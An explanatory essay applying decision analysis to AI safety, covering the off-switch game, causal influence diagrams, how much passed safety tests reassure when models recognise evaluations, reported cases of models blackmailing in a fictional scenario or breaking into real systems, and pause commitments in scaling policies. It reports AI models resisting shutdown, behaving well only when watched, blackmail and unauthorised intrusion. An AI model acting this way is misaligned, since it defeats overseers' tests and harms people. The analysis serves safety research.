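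The original paper assumed the machine's uncertainty followed a bell curve. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops that assumption and finds that the machine's choice depends on just five statistics, for any beliefs and any pattern of human error.

### What happens when the machine grows confident

The main objection is that the incentive to defer shrinks as the machine learns. If it comes to believe the action has only a 2% chance of being bad, L falls to 0.4 and G rises to 9.8. It should then defer only to a human who errs less than 4% of the time. A machine that is certain should defer only to a human who never errs. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. Once the machine has learned all it expects to learn about what people want, it learns nothing new from their instructions.

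That would do little harm if the machine had learned the right thing. But if its designers gave it a mistaken starting assumption, it may become confident of something false. People then have a greater need for the switch, and the machine has almost no incentive to obey it. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) constructs cases in which a programmer's error has this effect.

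Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that, in their model, the switch is the machine's only source of information about U. A machine with other sources might expect to do better by using those and ignoring the human. Designers also can't simply keep the machine very unsure, because in the paper's simulations, a machine that was less certain than its evidence warranted was more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss in usefulness grew with the number of actions it could choose from.

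*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a different approach, proposed by Thornley, that doesn't rely on uncertainty. The system would have no preference between running for a longer or a shorter time, so it would have no reason to give anything up to prevent its own shutdown or to bring it about. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) sets a similar target, in which the system's preferences about its task don't depend on its preferences about shutdown.

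All of this concerns what a system with known aims would do. The off-switch game assumes that the system aims to serve people, but nobody can yet be sure that training has given a language model that aim. The game is therefore better evidence about what to build than about how existing systems will behave.

### Reading incentives off a diagram

Decision analysts draw influence diagrams to help somebody choose. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) instead use them to predict what an AI system will do if training makes it very good at maximising its score. They require every arrow to represent a cause, and call the result a causal influence diagram.

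One of their examples is a system that chooses which posts to show a user and scores a point for each click. Arrows run from the posts to the user's opinions and clicks, and from the opinions to the clicks. Since a path leads from the system's decision through the user's opinions to its score, the system may have an incentive to change those opinions, for instance by making the user more extreme and so more predictable. If the score instead depended on the opinions the user held before seeing the posts, there would be no such path.

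An analyst can apply the same test to an off switch. If a system scores only for finished tasks and can affect whether it keeps running, a path leads from its decision through "still running" to its score. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) holds that a system has an incentive to control a variable only if it can influence that variable, because the aim is to predict behaviour. By that definition, a system that can't affect the switch has no incentive to control it, even though it might benefit from doing so.

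The method can also show which facts a system's behaviour should respond to. In another example, a university uses software to predict applicants' grades. Race affects which school an applicant attended, and the school affects the grade, so the software may end up responding to race, but only if it sees the school. In safety testing, the corresponding fact is whether the system is being tested. If behaving well benefits the system only during tests, any clue that distinguishes tests from real use is useful to it, and its best policy may respond to that clue.

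The diagram shows only that an incentive is possible. The incentive's strength depends on numbers the diagram leaves out, and a real system may fall well short of the best policy.

### How much a passed test should reassure

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 0.10 probability that its new system is misaligned. An aligned system passes the safety test 95% of the time, and a misaligned one passes 30% of the time. If the system passes, the probability that it is misaligned falls to

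0.10 × 0.30 / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.034.

If misaligned systems recognise the test and behave well in it, so that they also pass 95% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.10. The developer has then learned nothing from the pass.

| How often misaligned systems recognise the test | How often they pass | Chance of misalignment after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 30% | 3.4% | 61% |
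| Half the time | 62.5% | 6.8% | 45% |
| Always | 95% | 10% | 10% |

More tests may not help much if some misaligned systems recognise them. If none do and the results are independent, five passes reduce the probability of misalignment to roughly 0.03%. If half of all misaligned systems recognise every test, five passes reduce it only to 5.3%, and a thousand more would barely change that, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from systems that would pass every time.

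The 30% in the first row might be a good measurement from older systems that couldn't tell when they were being tested. It would be wrong for a newer system that could, even if the test stayed the same.

### Whether current models can tell

AI models can often distinguish tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for how reliably they do so, and finds that earlier measurements were unreliable. The ranking of the models tested could change depending on which model had produced the examples of real use, and a prompt that brought out the ability in one model could leave another guessing at close to chance. A developer filling in the first column of the table above therefore has no dependable figure.

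Some testers have already found it hard to interpret their results. Apollo Research tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model before release. According to Anthropic's published account, quoted by Igor Ivanov, Apollo saw no egregious misalignment, but the model remarked so often on possibly being in a test that Apollo expected to learn little without substantial further experiments. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, agreed with Anthropic in March that the risk of sabotage by this model was very low, but warned that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the evidence.

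According to Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026), Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an executive in 96 of 100 runs of one fictional scenario, while several later Claude models never did so in the original test. Anthropic cautioned that the later models might have already known about the test. The drop could therefore reflect better values, recognition of the scenario, or both.

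#### METR's October review

The *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that Anthropic's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive hidden misalignment. It offers four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, an examination of how Anthropic trained the current models, and the alignment assessment. Only the alignment assessment depends directly on how the current models behave in tests. The report lists as a limitation that awareness of being tested may be more common than Anthropic believes.

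Three METR researchers assessed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low. But they attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities, rather than to safeguards or alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it asked for no redactions.

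The reason for the low risk matters as much as the number. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned and a 1% chance that a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe. The risk is 0.1%. If the next model is capable enough to raise the second figure to 20%, the risk becomes 2%, even though the chance of misalignment hasn't changed. A developer who relies on the second figure being low has to estimate it again for every new model.

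### The case for treating present systems statistically

An analyst might reply that this treats present systems as more strategic than they are. A thief who reads about a new lock changes his plans, but a finished model stays the same from one run to the next until its developer retrains it. If it misbehaves in none of 10,000 comparable runs, its true rate of misbehaviour is probably below 0.03%, whether or not it makes real choices. *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (2026), an opinion article in The Korea Times, attributes recent misbehaviour to training that rewards narrow measures such as task completion and user approval. If that is right, the failures resemble manufacturing defects, which developers can measure and reduce.

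OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* gives this view some support. OpenAI found that models that think a lot about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, though one might expect the reverse. Models that scored better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the scores were still useful for comparing models even though their behaviour differed between the two settings.

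It is hard to know which runs are comparable. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems after being told that they were in a simulation. Anthropic found three of them among about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the model could have reached the internet, a rate of one in 47,000. The fourth was in a set of transcripts the first scan had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts of many kinds found the same four cases and nothing else as severe, a rate of one in 120 million. The second rate is lower mainly because most of those transcripts gave the model little chance to do anything similar. All four cases also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so they were hardly independent.

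Statistics work well for failures that happen often and in ordinary circumstances, but they can't rule out behaviour that would appear only in circumstances nobody has sampled. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) consider a model that would sabotage research only when confident that nobody would catch it. Such a model would show no sabotage in closely watched runs. For now, a sensible tree might use measured rates for everyday failures and add a separate branch for "the system recognises the test".

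### Planning for a choice one will make later

The decision maker's own future behaviour can also make a tree's results wrong. Rolling back the tree assigns each later decision node the value of its best option, which assumes that the decision maker will later choose what looks best now.

Suppose an AI company can either keep to small models or scale up and promise to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. Scaling up has a 30% chance of producing a model that crosses it. Today, the company assigns a utility of 0.92 to keeping to small models and 0.98 to scaling up without crossing the threshold. If a model does cross it, the company assigns 0.90 to pausing and 0.70 to carrying on.

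| Plan | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Keep to small models | 0.920 |
| Scale up, and pause if the model crosses the threshold | 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.956 |
| Scale up, and carry on regardless | 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.896 |

Rolling back the tree selects the second plan. But once the model crosses the threshold, the company will have customers waiting and investors to satisfy, and may prefer to carry on. Philosophers and economists distinguish three ways of dealing with such a change of preference.

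- A naive chooser picks the plan that looks best today without asking whether it will follow it. The company scales up, carries on, and ends up with the worst plan in the table.
- A sophisticated chooser predicts its later choice and picks the best plan that it will actually carry out. The company keeps to small models.
- A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and sticks to it because it has adopted it. The company scales up and pauses if it has to.

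The economist Robert Strotz analysed the first two in the 1950s, and the philosopher Edward McClennen defended the third in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). Critics of resolute choice ask why anyone should follow a plan after ceasing to prefer it. McClennen answered that people who can do so fare better by their own standards than people who can't. An analyst advising the company may not need to settle that argument, because the tree depends on whether this company can be resolute, given its board and its debts.

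A sophisticated company that might not carry out its planned pause can try to commit itself in advance, for example by giving an outside body the power to stop training. Making the pause certain would be worth up to 0.956 − 0.920 = 0.036 to the company. But a binding commitment also holds when the company has a good reason to break it. Dropping a pause because new evidence shows that the model is safe isn't a failure of resolve, and a well-drawn tree would include a branch for that evidence.

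### Probabilities for one's own acts

The company could also estimate the probability k that it will keep its promise. Scaling up is then worth 0.896 + 0.06 × k, which is better than keeping to small models if k is above 0.4.

The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi would have objected to some uses of that number. They held that people should not assign probabilities to the options they are deliberating about. These probabilities are not needed to make the choice, because an option's expected utility depends on what would happen if one took it, not on how likely one is to take it. They are also hard to interpret as betting odds. A company that thinks it has a 30% chance of pausing should be glad to pay $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if it pauses, but it can then simply pause and collect. Levi added that agents who know which option is best, and are sure they will choose rationally,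 would have to give every other option a probability of zero, which means those would no longer be options.

James Joyce, Wlodek Rabinowicz and Alan Hájek have defended self-prediction. People are often nearly sure what they will choose while still regarding the choice as theirs. The betting argument shows that bets are a poor way to measure such beliefs, because a bet can change the belief it is meant to measure, but it doesn't show that people lack these beliefs. People also need them to make other decisions, such as whether to book a hotel for a conference they will probably decide to attend.

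The two sides disagree less about a pause policy than they seem to, since Levi allowed people to predict their future choices. A board writing its policy this year can reasonably estimate k and use the estimate. Once the threshold is crossed and the board has to decide, it would be odd for it to use the estimate as an excuse, arguing that it will probably carry on and therefore may as well.

### Promises to pause at a threshold

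Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will handle increasingly dangerous models, shows why k is hard to estimate. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi complains that the third version, released in 2026, broke promises that many people had relied on. He calls the new text "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" because Anthropic can change it at any time. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he reports a similar charge from the critic Nathan Calvin, that the company had abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it couldn't give enough assurance about the risks.

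Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility. He also listed costly things it had done for safety, including keeping its Mythos models from general release between February and June while it built better safeguards against hacking. This is some evidence that Anthropic will hold back a product even when doing so is costly, but weaker evidence that it would stop training.

Someone also has to decide that a model has crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, went further and said that Anthropic seemed to have already passed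 the threshold of "dramatic acceleration". METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, which a company and its critics could interpret very differently. Anthropic had also updated the threshold since its previous risk report, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the change reflected better understanding or a wish to avoid crossing it.

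A promise to pause therefore involves two later choices, admitting that the threshold has been crossed and then pausing. Suppose the company in the example would admit to a real crossing 60% of the time, and would pause after 60% of those admissions. It would pause in only 36% of the cases in which it had promised to, which is below the 40% it needs, so it should keep to small models. Having an outside body judge the threshold could raise the share of crossings that are acknowledged without changing the company's resolve to pause.

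### Estimates of doom that already include the response

A similar confusion affects estimates of the probability of doom. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that governments will regulate AI strictly. The risk of catastrophe is 4% if they do and 34% if they don't. The forecaster's overall estimate is

0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.34 = 0.10.

A government that reads only the 10% might decide that the danger is too small to justify strict regulation. If others follow its lead, the risk is 34%. The forecaster was right to include the expected response in the total, but the government should not use that total to decide whether to regulate, because it already factors in the regulation that the government is thinking of dropping.

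Another forecaster might also say 10% but believe that regulation makes no difference. The two forecasters would give the same overall estimate while disagreeing by 30 percentage points about the effect of regulation. Carlsmith's estimates raise the same issue, since his 40% probability that $1 trillion of damage would lead to a permanent loss of human power already allowed for people trying to bring the problem under control.

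A government should therefore ask forecasters for one probability for each policy it might adopt, and ask what each policy would cause. Governments are more likely to regulate when AI already looks dangerous, so a forecaster who merely imagines a world with strict rules may picture a more dangerous world than the rules would create.

Publishing an overall risk estimate can change the risk, but the estimate need not defeat itself like the attack rankings described earlier. Suppose the chance of strict regulation is 50% plus twice the published risk, because governments are more likely to act on alarming forecasts. Publishing 10% would make regulation 70% likely and the true risk 13%. Publishing 20% would make regulation 90% likely and the true risk 7%. But publishing 11.9% would make regulation 74% likely and the true risk 11.9%, matching the forecast. Economists have known since the 1950s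 that such a self-consistent forecast exists if people's reactions change smoothly with the published number. Even though the forecast would be accurate, a government would be making a mistake if it took it as a reason to relax.
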